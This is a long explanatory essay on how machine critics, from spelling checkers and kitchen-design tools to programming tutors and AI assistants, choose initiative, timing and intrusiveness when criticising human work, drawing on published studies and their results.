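# When and how a machine should criticise human work: initiative, timing and intrusiveness

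## What a machine critic is and the three choices its designer makes

A machine critic is a program that examines work a person has proposed or is still producing and reports what may be wrong with it. The most familiar examples are the spelling and grammar checkers in word processors. Since the early 1980s, researchers have built others for engineers, programmers, doctors planning treatments and designers laying out rooms. Recent AI assistants comment on prose, code and graphic design.

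The designer of a machine critic must decide what it checks and, separately, how it behaves towards the person doing the work. Its behaviour depends on three choices: who starts the exchange (initiative), when in the work a critique arrives (timing), and how far the critique forces the person to stop and attend to it (intrusiveness).

### Two inputs

Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, define a critic as a program that takes a problem statement and a person's solution and returns an opinion on what is wrong with that solution, whereas an expert system takes only the problem and returns its own answer.

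A program needs to know less when it has the person's solution to work on. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, distinguishes two ways of producing a critique. A comparative critic works out its own solution and reports where the person's differs by more than some threshold. This works poorly in fields where several very different solutions are equally good, because the program flags any large departure from its own. An analytical critic checks the person's solution against a set of rules without solving the problem itself, as a spelling checker can correct a letter it could not have written. The rules can be few. HYDRA, a program for designing kitchens, had 24, and in one study that Irandoust cites, its critiques helped both amateur and expert designers.

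Machine critics began as a way to fix expert systems that doctors disliked using. ONCOCIN recommended treatments for cancer patients, and a doctor who preferred something else had to change or override the recommendation. Langlotz and Shortliffe reported in 1983 that this was the most frequent complaint about the program. Since a doctor's plan might differ only slightly from the program's, they had the doctor enter a plan first, and ONCOCIN then determined whether the difference was large enough to mention. Robbins (1998) points out in *Design Critiquing Systems* that the emphasis was still on explaining the program's own plan, and the doctor's plan served only to select which parts needed explaining. Miller's ATTENDING, a critic of anaesthesia plans from the same period, gave the doctor's plan more weight.

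There is some evidence that letting the person go first can prevent errors as well as spare feelings. In an experiment that Irandoust describes, Guerlain and colleagues studied laboratory staff identifying antibodies in blood. Some had a computer perform the task for them, while others performed it themselves and the computer critiqued their work. Where the computer's knowledge was adequate, the two groups' error rates did not differ statistically. On a case that its knowledge did not fit, misdiagnoses rose by 29% among users of the automated version. One case is weak support for a general rule, but a plausible explanation is that people who have worked through a case themselves can compare their own conclusion with the machine's.

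### One dishwasher, several critics

In *Embedding Computer-Based Critics in the Contexts of Design*, Fischer, Nakakoji and colleagues describe a designer called Bob who is planning a kitchen in HYDRA, the successor to a program called JANUS. When Bob puts the dishwasher next to a cabinet, a message immediately appears in a window: "The dishwasher is too far from the sink." Bob opens the attached explanation, learns that plumbing guidelines require the dishwasher to be within one metre of the sink, and moves it.

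HYDRA's designers made all three choices. For initiative, they chose an unprompted critic, which monitors the work and issues critiques without being asked. The alternative is an on-request critic, which runs only when the person invokes it.

They timed the message to appear just after the error. It could also have appeared before the error, when Bob finished the work, or at a natural pause. A natural pause is a moment between two units of work when Bob has little to hold in memory, such as after he has placed the appliances and before he starts on the cupboards.

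On intrusiveness, they chose a negotiated interruption, which signals that a message exists and lets the person open it or leave it. An immediate interruption, such as a pop-up dialog, requires the person to deal with the message before continuing work. Both terms come from the researcher Daniel McFarlane's scheme of four kinds of interruption. The most intrusive option is the hard stop, which blocks an action altogether or until the person meets some demanding condition.

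The same one-metre rule could produce any of the behaviours below. The second row shows what HYDRA does in Bob's story, and the others are variations on it.

| Initiative | Timing | Intrusiveness | What Bob experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | Before the error | Negotiated | Bob picks a dishwasher from the palette and a small marker appears on the sink; clicking it brings up the one-metre rule |
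| Unprompted | Just after the error | Negotiated | A message appears in a side window, and Bob can carry on drawing |
| Unprompted | Just after the error | Immediate | A dialog covers the floor plan until Bob answers it |
| Unprompted | At a natural pause | Negotiated | The message appears only once Bob has placed the last appliance |
| Unprompted | At completion | Hard stop | Bob cannot export the plan while the dishwasher is too far away |
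| On request | Whenever Bob asks | Negotiated | Bob presses "check" and gets a list to consult or leave |
| On request | At completion | Immediate | Bob runs a final check, which presents one problem at a time and requires an answer to each |

So the choices vary independently, except that a critic that works on request leaves most of the control over timing to the person. People may ask late. In a study of FRAMER, a critic for window layouts, many users invoked it only when they thought they had finished. A program can also offer both kinds of initiative. JANUS critiqued unprompted and also had a "critique all" command.

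Everyday software occupies different cells of the same table. The red underline beneath a misspelt word is unprompted, appears just after the error and lets the writer keep typing. A grammar check that the writer runs on a finished document is on-request and comes at completion. An email program's warning about a missing attachment when the sender presses "Send" is unprompted and also comes at completion, but its dialog box is an immediate interruption. In 1993, Silverman and Wenig classed spelling checkers with grammar checkers as programs that the user runs on a whole text. The underline made spelling checks unprompted and moved them to just after each error, and neither change required a better dictionary.

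Very early criticism can be bearable if it is unintrusive. Robbins describes Argo/UML, a tool for drawing software designs, in which adding a new class (a building block of a program) immediately triggers critiques that the class has no name, no methods and no links to anything else. The designer was probably about to add these, and the critiques disappear as they are added. Argo/UML shows the critiques as small marks on the diagram and entries in a list, whereas dialog boxes would make the tool unusable.

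These choices are also separate in current AI assistants. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, tested unprompted suggestions about code quality in a commercial programming tool. The suggestions came after the programmer committed a change to the project's history, after the programmer declined an edit by the AI, and when the programmer typed an ambiguous request. A pop-up in the corner of the screen followed a commit, while an ambiguous request triggered a light cue inside the editor. The writers interviewed for *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) also distinguished initiative, timing and appearance. They found unrequested suggestions unintrusive when these appeared at the edge of the screen and faded. They called a suggestion well timed if it matched what they were trying to do at that moment, and cared little whether it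 followed a particular event, such as a pause, which a program can detect much more easily.

The designer also decides what a critique contains, separately from the other three choices. The message about the dishwasher might state only that something is wrong near the sink, cite the plumbing rule, or propose a new position.

### Active, passive, proactive

Researchers use "active" and "passive" in two senses. In the critiquing literature, an "active" critic comments unprompted and a "passive" critic comments on request. Researchers who study security warnings use the same words to describe how intrusive a warning is.

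Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, sent sixty people simulated phishing emails, which link to fake copies of real websites, and watched how they responded to their browsers' warnings. In this study, an "active" warning interrupts people and forces them to notice it, while a "passive" one indicates the danger without interrupting. Of the participants who saw active warnings, 79% heeded them, compared with one of the ten assigned to the passive warning. Researchers who study critiquing systems would call both kinds active, because nobody had requested them.

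Both literatures find that "active beats passive", but they mean different things by the words. Fischer and colleagues report that designers invoke an on-request critic too late, while Egelman and colleagues report that people pass over a warning that does not stop them. The distinction is unclear even within security research. The passive warning in Egelman and colleagues' experiment was a small pop-up box, which the researchers counted as passive because it offered no choices and made no recommendation.

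Some later work on warnings avoids the pair by naming the variables separately. In *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings*, Pham, Lenzini and Pöhn varied timing, placement, content and "level of friction", which is close to intrusiveness, in sessions with 18 people. They found that timing could shift people's worry from the suspicious link to the app displaying the warning, which they feared might be invading their privacy.

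"Proactive" is worse because it has two meanings within the same field. Irandoust gives both on one page. A proactive critic can be one that comments unasked, or one that guides a person before a decision, in contrast to a "reactive" critic of work already done. Papers on AI assistants mostly use the word to mean "unasked". *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), for example, uses it for shifting part of the initiative from the user to the system. An unasked suggestion that appears after a programmer commits a change is therefore proactive in the first sense but reactive in the second. *A Taxonomy and Mapping of Computer-based Critiquing Tools*, by Mohd Ali, Hosking and Grundy, uses the word more loosely still, describing critics in general as providing proactive guidelines.

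### Three outcomes that can pull apart

Studies of critics measure success in three main ways. *Errors caught or prevented* are the faults absent from the finished work that would have been there without the critic. If Bob reads the message but leaves the dishwasher where it is, that fault does not count. *Annoyance and workload* include the time spent reading messages, the irritation, and the resumption cost, which is the time lost and errors made in getting back into interrupted work. *Uptake* is the share of critiques that lead the person to change the work.

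A critique without uptake usually ends in an override, which is a decision to proceed despite the critique, whether or not the person read it. Many overrides are correct because the critique was a false alarm, about something that was not wrong or not worth changing. According to Fischer and colleagues, JANUS produced many false alarms because its only built-in goal was a good kitchen in general, and it had no information about what a particular designer was trying to achieve.

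A critic can have higher uptake and still remove fewer errors. Suppose a kitchen plan contains ten faults. A cautious critic reports four of them and nothing else, and the designer fixes all four, so uptake is 100%. If looser rules lead the critic to issue thirty messages, nine of them about real faults, and the designer fixes those nine, the critic removes more than twice as many errors. But uptake falls to 30%, and the designer reads 21 useless messages. Which critic is better depends on how much harm a missed fault does and on whether the designer will still be reading the messages in the next project.

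High uptake can also mislead. After the plumbing message, Bob moves the dishwasher to the right of the sink. A second critique recommends the left side because the specification lists a left-handed cook, and Bob moves it there. When he switches to a view of the design that considers resale value, a third critique recommends the right side because most buyers are right-handed, and he complies again. Uptake is three out of three, and the dishwasher is back where it was after the first message. Bob had a reason for each move, but Fischer and colleagues observed that users who do not understand a suggestion tend to follow it whether or not it suits their situation.

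A critic can give somewhat better advice if it asks the user for more information, but its questions interrupt the user's work. In a simulation by Kuilboer and colleagues, which Irandoust summarises, human reviewers commented on general practitioners' decisions in 87 patient visits. The reviewers asked for further information 90 times, and the doctors supplied it for 64% of the requests. With the additional facts, the reviewers changed 26% of their comments and added 15 new ones. Kuilboer and colleagues thought doctors would be more likely to reject a critic that asked such questions, because it would interrupt their routine more often.

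Feedback that helps during a task may also do harm that only shows later. *VizCrit* (2026) tested a machine critic of visual designs on 36 novices and varied how directly the feedback pointed to a fix. Feedback that offered solutions improved the designs and did not hinder learning within the study, though it may encourage people to rely on the tool too much.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) shows the conflict most plainly. It compared a programming assistant that only answered requests with two versions that also intervened unasked. Across 857 exchanges, programmers using the two unprompted versions needed less effort to interpret what the AI was doing and felt more productive, but they also felt more disrupted. They complained most strongly about the version that gave no visible sign of the AI's presence. Disruptions were less frequent in the other version, which showed where the AI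 was working and kept its messages in threads.

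## Whether the critic should wait to be asked

An on-request critic can help only the people who consult it. People ask for a check when they suspect that something is wrong, and the argument for an unprompted critic starts from the many errors that raise no suspicion. When Bob puts the dishwasher beside the cabinet, he does not know the one-metre rule or has forgotten it, so the floor plan looks fine to him and he has no reason to press "check". The fault stays in the kitchen if he never presses it, and if he presses it out of routine at the end, he will already have fitted the cupboards around the dishwasher when he learns that it must move.

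Lemke and Fischer (1990) state in *A Cooperative Problem Solving System for User Interface* that people do not search for information they do not know exists.

The premise about suspicion is too strong. Writers run spelling checks on documents they believe to be clean, and a careful designer could press "check" every ten minutes. Only observation can show whether people do this early and often enough. Some people also know they have gone wrong and still do not ask. *Hints* (Razzaq and Heffernan, 2010) cites Aleven and Koedinger's study of tutoring software, in which students often did not request a hint after making several errors. Some students would rather guess than read a hint. An unprompted critic would show them the hint, though it could not make them read it.

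One argument for waiting is that someone who presses "check" has already stopped work, wants an answer and is ready to read it. An unrequested message may arrive when that person is halfway through something else. Fischer and colleagues, who built critics that speak up unprompted, concede that these can break a designer's concentration and interfere with creative work. They add that a remark is more intrusive when it concerns a different level of detail from the one the designer is working at, such as a comment on cupboard handles when the designer is still deciding where the walls go.

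An unprompted critic is also likely to make more irrelevant remarks than one that waits to be asked, even if both use the same rules. It checks the work in every unfinished state, including states the person was about to change, whereas an on-request critic checks only what the person chooses to submit. Waiting may also help students learn. Burton and Brown (1982, quoted by Razzaq and Heffernan) wrote that a computer coach robs students of a discovery each time it tells them something, and that students need practice in detecting their own errors.

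Both arguments can be right, since one is mainly about catching errors and the other is mainly about annoyance, control and learning. A designer choosing between the two kinds of critic needs to know how late people ask for criticism, how much harm the delay does, and how much people mind a critic that does not wait.

### FRAMER's change of initiative

In the critiquing literature, the usual evidence for unprompted critics comes from FRAMER, Lemke and Fischer's critic for window layouts. They collected its rules by interviewing the designers of existing systems. Under one of these rules, if a designer let users type commands as well as use the mouse but gave the window no pane to type into, the critic suggested adding one. A designer could easily miss this fault because the choice of input and the arrangement of panes are separate decisions, and each looks reasonable alone.

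Designers using the first version of FRAMER had to invoke its critics themselves. Lemke and Fischer videotaped people thinking aloud as they used it, and found that even these critics substantially improved performance compared with a construction kit, which supplied the building blocks but no advice. But designers called on the critics only once they thought they had finished, too late for the advice to steer them away from bad solutions. Fischer and colleagues later wrote that repairs had by then become "prohibitively expensive".

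Lemke and Fischer therefore changed the critics in the second version so that a message appeared as soon as the designer made a poor decision, without the designer having to ask. They report that this was "much more effective".

That judgement is hard to assess, because Lemke and Fischer give no figures for the comparison, do not say how they measured effectiveness, and had also changed other things. Users of the first version tended to build every window from scratch, so the second version made them start from an example in a catalogue. This eliminated many low-level tasks and, presumably, some of the mistakes that people make in them. The second version also added a checklist, because designers new to this kind of program had not known what steps to take. A checklist divides the work into parts, so people using it might have consulted even an on-request critic earlier, after finishing each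 part instead of the whole design.

Lemke and Fischer's observation that people using the first version asked late is more reliable than the comparison, because later changes to the program don't affect it.

The second version was also particularly unobtrusive for an unprompted critic. Its messages appeared in a side window headed "Things to take care of", which showed only those about the checklist item the designer had selected. Designers could reject optional suggestions, ask for an explanation, or have the program repair some faults. Only a few messages were mandatory, such as one requiring panes to cover the whole window, without which FRAMER could not generate working code. So FRAMER is some evidence for a critic that comments unasked at the edge of the screen about the current task, but not for one that interrupts.

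### Four versions of a programming tutor

Albert Corbett and John Anderson, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, came much closer to varying only who took the initiative. They worked with a tutor for the programming language LISP that compared each piece of code a student typed with solutions it could generate itself. The tutor taught students as well as criticising their code, but at each error, like any machine critic, it could either comment or wait to be asked.

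*The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program* (Corbett and Anderson, 1990) compared four versions of a programming tutor. The standard version interrupted at every error, displayed a message, deleted the faulty code and made the student try again. An error-flagging version showed faulty code in bold type and left the student to fix it, ask for an explanation or carry on. An on-demand version gave no feedback until the student asked for a check, then reported the first error it found. The fourth version gave no help while the student was coding.

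Fifty-five students worked through the 20 exercises in the first two lessons. Of the 11 who had the on-demand version, only three asked it to check their code, and only two asked more than once. Students with the flagging version corrected 58% of their errors immediately, although they did not have to. Corbett and Anderson concluded that students respond passively to control, in that they tend not to ask for help that the tutor does not offer and tend to deal with an error as soon as the tutor marks it.

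The lessons were easy enough that most students could finish them without help, and the four groups did not differ significantly in the time they took or in their test scores. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) reports a longer experiment, in which students took five lessons that ended with recursion, where a function calls itself. In 90% of the exercises, students with the on-demand version waited until they had a preliminary solution before asking for feedback. Lemke and Fischer saw the same behaviour in FRAMER's users. Students with the flagging version fixed 80% of their errors immediately.

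With harder material, students finished fastest with the standard version, then with flagging, then with feedback on demand. Those without feedback took about three times as long as those with the standard version and failed to solve a quarter of the exercises. The three groups with feedback still scored about equally on the tests afterwards. Corbett and Anderson (2001), in *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring*, also found that interrupted students finished fastest and that all three groups with feedback did equally well on tests.

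The table below shows the accuracy and speed of individual steps in the 1990 experiment alongside the test scores from the five-lesson experiment. In each step, a student typed one element of code. The step data cover only the first time in lesson 2 that a student needed a particular programming rule.

| Version of the tutor | Initiative and intrusiveness | Steps correct, 1990 | Seconds per correct step, 1990 | Test score after five lessons |
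|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unprompted, immediate interruption | 83% | 18.9 | 55% |
| Error flagging | Unprompted, negotiated interruption | 62% | 11.5 | 55% |
| On demand | On request | 59% | 15.7 | 58% |
| No feedback | None while coding | 59% | 15.0 | 43% |

Students who expected an interruption made fewer errors but worked more slowly at each step. Corbett and Anderson suggest that they grew cautious because the tutor reacted so strongly to each mistake. An unprompted critic can therefore change how people work even when it makes no criticism. Some of the difference may instead arise because the standard version of the tutor made students enter their code in a fixed order, while the other versions let them type and edit freely.

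The comparison between flagging errors unprompted and giving feedback on demand is cleaner, because both versions used the same editor and could give the same explanations. They differed mainly in whether the student had to ask where the errors were. Unprompted flags saved students time on the harder lessons but made no difference to what they could do afterwards.

Asking late did little harm here, but the reasons may not apply to other work. In the 1990 experiment an average exercise took between four and five minutes, so a student who discovered an error at the end had only minutes of work to repair. Students with the flagging and on-demand versions also had their code checked at the end of each exercise, whether or not they asked, and could not go on to the next until it was correct. The experiments show when people ask, but not how many errors remain when people do not ask and nobody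 checks at the end.

The tutor was also rarely wrong. When students completed a solution that it did not recognise, it ran the code on test cases, and only about 5% of those solutions worked. Students who acted on the bold type therefore had more reason to comply quickly than designers using JANUS, which raised many false alarms about kitchens.

A questionnaire in the 1990 experiment provides some evidence for the premise that people don't suspect their own errors. Corbett and Anderson asked students to rate the difficulty of the exercises from 1 to 7. The average was 4.1 with the standard version, 3.9 with flagging, 3.4 on demand and 2.8 with no feedback, so the students who received the least help thought the work easiest. Among students whose tutor pointed out errors unasked, those who found the exercises harder tended to score worse on the test, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.53. In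 the other two groups the correlations were about 0.25 and could easily have arisen by chance. The groups were small and the differences in average rating only marginally significant, but the results suggest that people who hear about their errors only when they ask are worse at judging whether they need to ask.

Students rated all four versions about equally, including the one that deleted their code. In the longer experiment, they appreciated immediate help more as the exercises became harder.

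### When asking worked better

Razzaq and Heffernan obtained the opposite result with 72 pupils aged 12 to 14, who used a mathematics tutor for one class period. Sixty-one completed both halves of the experiment. Each pupil had to click a button to see a hint on one algebra topic, while on another a hint appeared after every wrong answer. Razzaq and Heffernan varied the order of topics and conditions, and tested the pupils on four problems before and after each topic.

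On a four-problem test, pupils improved by an average of 0.137 (about half a problem) with hints on request and 0.04 (about a sixth of a problem) with automatic hints. The difference was statistically significant but imprecisely estimated, with a 95% confidence interval for the effect size running from 0.02, almost no effect, to 0.74.

The advantage came from the pupils who asked for many hints. Razzaq and Heffernan suggest that these pupils knew when a hint would be useful and found automatic hints distracting. Pupils who asked for few hints learned about equally whether hints were automatic or on request, which weakens the case for unprompted critique, since it is meant to help people who do not ask. But stronger pupils asked for about half as many hints as weaker ones, so some of the infrequent askers probably did not need help.

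The pupils had also used the tutor with on-request hints all year, and Razzaq and Heffernan acknowledge that the automatic hints may have confused them. Pupils could also finish a problem without learning how to solve it, because the last hint in each series gave the answer. The difference between learning and correct work matters a good deal if the critic is there to train a designer, but much less if the client only needs a kitchen without faults.

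### Expected and actual annoyance

People who have never worked with a competent unprompted assistant tend to expect a bad experience with one. In *Be Quiet?*, Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko (2003) investigated whether people disliked Clippy, the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office, because it offered help unasked or because its help was poor. To remove poor quality as a factor, they had a hidden person operate their assistant, a talking face in the corner of the screen.

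Forty-nine students edited a document in an unfamiliar program controlled only by key combinations. One group had a printed manual, another could ask an assistant questions aloud, and a third had an assistant that also made suggestions unasked. The hidden operator playing the assistant followed strict rules. The assistant could suggest a command when the student was doing something inefficiently, such as moving the cursor through a sentence one character at a time, or when the next command was predictable, such as pasting after copying. It could suggest only five of the commands, each only once.

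The groups' performance did not differ significantly. Students took 874 seconds with the unprompted assistant, 869 with the one that waited and 805 with the manual, and the groups remembered about the same number of commands afterwards. Some other unprompted systems have done better. Xiao and colleagues cite COACH, which gave unsolicited advice to people learning LISP. Its users wrote five times as many functions as those who had the system without that advice.

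Of the 15 students who had received unrequested suggestions, 12 spoke favourably of them. As a group, they did not find the assistant intrusive and strongly agreed that its suggestions came at the right time. Only four of the 18 students whose assistant had waited to be asked said they would like it to make suggestions without being asked. All the students knew Clippy, and they usually called it "annoying".

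Xiao and colleagues conclude that unrequested suggestions are not a problem in themselves if they are relevant. A machine critic would have a harder time. The students received at most five unrequested messages in about fifteen minutes, chosen by a person with full knowledge of the editor. Some of the messages resembled critiques because they pointed out a slow way of working, but none pointed out a fault in the document itself. The experimenters had also invented the editor, so no student's pride depended on knowing its key combinations.

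The programmers in *Assistance or Disruption?* had more mixed feelings about unrequested help, which made them feel productive but also disrupted them. Their assistants helped with programming in general, not just by reporting faults, so the result is more about unrequested help than unrequested critique. It still suggests that competent help can annoy people absorbed in demanding work.

### What an unrequested remark implies

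People sometimes resist unprompted help for reasons other than lost time. An unrequested offer from a colleague, for example, can imply that the recipient is not managing. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether an offer from an AI has the same effect. They measured "self-threat", the feeling that something challenges one's sense of being competent, with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

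In the first experiment, 761 working adults in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help and the helper had agreed. Others read that a message had popped up as they worked: "Hey, let me help you with this." The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor.

| Helper | Self-threat when the person asked | Self-threat when the help came unasked |
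|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help from either source, but the increase was three times as large for the colleague. Asking the AI for help was already more threatening than asking the colleague. Harari and Amir argue that a colleague's help is less threatening because people expect to return the favour, and that they have no such expectation with a program. Waiting to be asked therefore spares people only part of the discomfort of being helped by a machine.

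For the AI, the effect of initiative was small. It accounted for less than 1% of the variation in self-threat, and people's average willingness to accept help fell from 5.43 to 4.91. Harari and Amir ran a second experiment with 571 people and a fictional assistant built into PowerPoint. Self-threat was 2.93 when the assistant offered help and waited for permission, 2.84 when it delivered a draft without asking, and 2.47 when the person had requested help. Asking permission did not make the intrusion less threatening, so opening with "Would you like some feedback?" is unlikely to soften an unprompted critic much.

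These people were imagining an assistant, though, and the students in Xiao and colleagues' study show how badly people can predict an experience by imagining it. Harari and Amir measured what people said they would do and make no claim about what people do in practice. But their task put a person's competence on display, so it resembles professional design or medicine more than Xiao's editing exercise does. Neither study shows how a professional feels after a month with a critic that comments without being asked.

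It is also unclear whether a critique would sting more than an offer of help. A critique says that something is wrong, whereas the pop-up in the experiment made no comment on the presentation. But a critique such as "The dishwasher is too far from the sink" is about the design rather than the person who made it. Harari and Amir cite earlier research on feedback in which people responded less constructively when their attention went to themselves instead of the task. By that reasoning, a specific remark about the work could be easier to take than a friendly offer of help to a person who seems to be struggling.

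An unprompted critic has to monitor the work, and being watched may have drawbacks too. Xiao and colleagues describe an experiment by Rickenberg and Reeves in which people were more anxious and made more mistakes when an animated character on the screen monitored them than when it ignored them, though the effect depended on personality. A critic can monitor the work without appearing as a character.

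### Dividing the initiative

Since preferences differ, a critic could let people switch unprompted comments on and off. Xiao and colleagues report that Wendy Mackay recommended this in 2001, and Harari and Amir suggest letting people set the level of initiative separately for different tasks. But people will choose according to what they expect. If only four students in 18 like the idea of unrequested suggestions before they have had any, most people will leave them off when that is the default, including some who would have found them useful. Having them on by default at least lets people judge from experience.

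A critic can also run its check when the person does something they would do anyway. In FRAMER's second version, designers ticked a checklist item when they had finished with it, and the program verified that part of the design before letting the tick appear. The designer chose the moment but did not have to suspect an error or remember to ask for criticism. AI Consult, which criticises clinicians' decisions in Kenya, changed in a similar way when its developers replaced a button with automatic review.

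The error-flagging tutor divided the initiative differently, marking errors unasked but explaining them only on request. This fully meets the argument for unprompted critique, which shows only that people need to learn that a problem exists, after which they can ask about it. It also meets much of the argument for waiting, since the student decides when to deal with the mark and whether to read more about it. But the mark itself still draws attention and tells people they have made a mistake.

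## Whether to critique during the work or after it is finished

The designer of an unprompted critic has to decide when it comments. In Bob's kitchen, the critic could object before the error, while he is still dragging the dishwasher towards the far cabinet, or just after he drops it there. It could also wait until he finishes a stage, such as placing the appliances, or until he exports the completed plan.

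The end of a stage is often a natural pause, when an interruption disrupts the work little. Timing also affects how much work a fault can spoil, how often the critic objects to something that is merely unfinished, and whether the person has formed a judgement before hearing the machine's.

### How rework grows

The main argument for early criticism is that people build on their mistakes. Suppose Bob makes twelve more decisions after placing the dishwasher, spending ten minutes on each, and every third decision depends on where the dishwasher is. Moving the dishwasher on the plan takes five minutes, and redoing each dependent decision takes another ten.

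| When Bob learns of the fault | Decisions made since | Decisions to redo | Rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he lets go of the dishwasher | 0 | 0 | None |
| Just after he places it | 0 | 0 | 5 minutes |
| At the end of the appliance stage | 3 | 1 | 15 minutes |
| At completion | 12 | 4 | 45 minutes |

Most of the time saved comes from telling Bob before he builds on the fault. Telling him before he commits it saves only five minutes more, because a dishwasher on a plan is easy to move. The difference would be much larger if he were cutting a worktop. If no later decision depends on a fault, early criticism saves no rework. For example, a misspelt word takes as long to correct at the end of an essay as it does straight away.

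The table probably understates the harm of delay, because it assumes that Bob can find and repair a fault as quickly at the end as at the beginning. Saff and Ernst (2004), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Continuous Testing During Development*, explain why programmers often cannot. When a programmer discovers an error late, there are more changes to search through for its cause, the programmer remembers them less clearly, and code written in the meantime may need changing too. Programmers also tend to run tests when they feel least confident. Some of the hardest errors come from changes that seemed harmless, which programmers neither test soon afterwards nor remember as possible causes.

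Saff and Ernst had earlier monitored programmers at work and measured how long each error went unnoticed and how long it then took to fix. Errors that went unnoticed for longer also took longer to fix. *Reducing wasted development time via continuous testing* (2003) puts the time lost to late discovery and to stopping work for tests at 10–15% of development time. That estimate treats the delay as the cause of the longer repair, but subtle errors may be harder both to notice and to fix.

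### Testing code as students write it

Saff and Ernst then ran an experiment with students on a software engineering course at MIT. The students had to complete partly written programs, and received tests that the finished programs should pass. One group had a tool that ran the tests in the background whenever they stopped typing for about five seconds. If any failed, a short notice appeared at the bottom of the editing window, and the student could click on it for details or carry on typing. A second group saw such notices only for compilation errors, which prevent the computer from turning the code into a working program. A third group saw no notices. Everyone could run all the tests with one keystroke and get the results within about five seconds.

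Twenty-two students did the first assignment and 17 of them did the second, usually with a different version of the tools. Without notices, 27% of the submitted programs passed every test, compared with 50% with compilation notices and 78% with both compilation and test notices. Students who finished took between ten and eleven hours on average in every group, so early criticism helped them produce correct programs without making them faster. Saff and Ernst suspect that students worked for as long as they had planned and then handed in whatever they had.

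The experiment changed both who started the checks and when they ran. All the students could have tested early, and many of those without the test notices said they had tested throughout, about once every 20 minutes on average. Only 33% of their programs were correct. This suggests that being able to check early helps much less than having checks run automatically, but it leaves the separate effect of timing unclear.

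The conditions also favoured the tool. Only 34 of the 100 students on the course volunteered, and they had less experience of the programming language than those who declined. The staff had written a full set of tests in advance, which programmers rarely have when they begin new work. Even so, one student reported that constant testing "made me look for a quick fix" instead of searching for the underlying problem, and sometimes gave the false impression that a section was finished.

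### Warnings in mid-movement

Mistakes in assembling physical objects may be harder to undo than a bad line of code, which a programmer can delete seconds after typing it. Two experiments led by researchers at the University of Bonn tested warnings that arrive while the person's hand is still moving.

In *TRAFA*, Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to stack seven coloured Duplo blocks in an order that a screen had displayed for one second. A camera above the table followed their hands, and a program predicted how they would move over the next second. If a hand seemed about to add the wrong block, the program flashed the screen red, sounded a warning, or did both. The screen also showed the colour that should come next, and the sound included a spoken colour. In the reactive version, the program gave the same messages only after the person had placed the wrong block.

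The second experiment used a tangram, a puzzle of seven flat pieces that form a larger figure. People could place the pieces in any order, so there was no single correct next move. In *TanCRAFT*, Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) had 20 new participants build four animals, each with a different kind of feedback and a four-minute limit. Besides the reactive and predictive versions, they tested continuous feedback, a tone that grew louder with the program's confidence that a mistake was coming.

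| Average per trial | No feedback | After the error | Before the error | Continuous tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Blocks:* trials without a wrong placement | 12.5% | 15% | 65% | – |
| *Blocks:* departures from the required order | 2.70 | 2.06 | 0.74 | – |
| *Blocks:* messages | – | 2.3 | 2.5 | – |
| *Blocks:* seconds taken | 33.1 | 47.1 | 46.9 | – |
| *Tangram:* mistakes | 4.90 | 1.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
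| *Tangram:* messages | – | 1.20 | 2.75 | 1.85 |
| *Tangram:* workload rating (lower is better) | 3.63 | 3.20 | 3.05 | 3.32 |
| *Tangram:* seconds taken | 193.8 | 172.9 | 148.5 | 170.1 |

The jump from 15% to 65% overstates the benefit of the predictive warnings. A trial counted as a failure as soon as someone placed a wrong block, even if they then removed it, so feedback given after a wrong placement could never make the trial a success. The number of departures from the required order is a fairer measure, because it also reflects whether a message helped people avoid further errors. Early warnings were still clearly better by this measure, and all 20 participants departed from the order less often with them.

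Some of that benefit may have come from getting the answer in time to use it. Few people can memorise seven colours in one second. A participant who had forgotten the order could carry any block towards the stack and learn the right colour before putting it down. That participant would need to be told the colour about as often with either version, which is consistent with the nearly equal number of messages.

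People who received messages about the blocks, whether before or after an error, took longer than people who received none. Mokhtar and colleagues observed that participants became more careful with the predictive warnings and sometimes paused to reconsider. The students whose LISP tutor interrupted them at every error slowed down similarly. Of the 20 participants in the blocks study, twelve preferred warnings before an error, seven preferred messages afterwards and one preferred neither.

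In the tangram experiment, early warnings led to significantly fewer mistakes than reactive feedback or no feedback. People also rated their workload lower with early warnings than with no feedback, but the difference from reactive feedback was small. The continuous tone reduced the average number of mistakes slightly more, but the difference was too small to mean much with 20 people. The tone was more tiring than occasional warnings but less tiring than working without feedback.

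Errors were much harder to predict with the tangram. When Mokhtar and colleagues ran the program on recordings of people who had worked without early warnings, it predicted 77% of the mistakes, but only 45% of its warnings were correct. The recordings contained 96 mistakes and 402 harmless placements, which implies roughly 74 useful warnings and 90 false alarms. With the blocks, the program correctly predicted which one a person would place next 99% of the time. Even simply assuming that people would place whatever they had just touched was right 96% of the time. People building the tangram animals evidently coped with the false alarms, perhaps because each one made them hesitate only for a moment and the session was short.

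### Whether a warning before an error is a critique

There may be nothing to criticise before an error. If the one-metre rule appears whenever someone picks a dishwasher from the palette, every designer sees it, including those who were about to put the dishwasher in the right place. "Reminder" would be a more natural word for this than "criticism". Silverman (1992), in *Building a better critic*, uses "criticism" more broadly and includes among the parts of a critic "influencers", which offer positive criticism before or during a task.

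A more useful test is whether the message depends on something this person has done or proposed. The block warnings pass this test, because they appear only when a particular hand is carrying the wrong block towards the stack. They come before the error only because Mokhtar and colleagues count an error once the block has been placed. If reaching for the wrong block were the error, the same warnings would come just after it. So it is often clearer to ask whether a critique arrives before or after the person has done something hard to undo.

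*Critiquing* (Gertner, 1996) describes TraumaTIQ, a program that criticises doctors' treatment of gunshot and stab wounds to the chest and abdomen. Many scans and operations need equipment or rooms that doctors must request in advance, and doctors can withdraw a request until someone carries it out. A program can therefore treat an order as a proposal and criticise it before it affects the patient.

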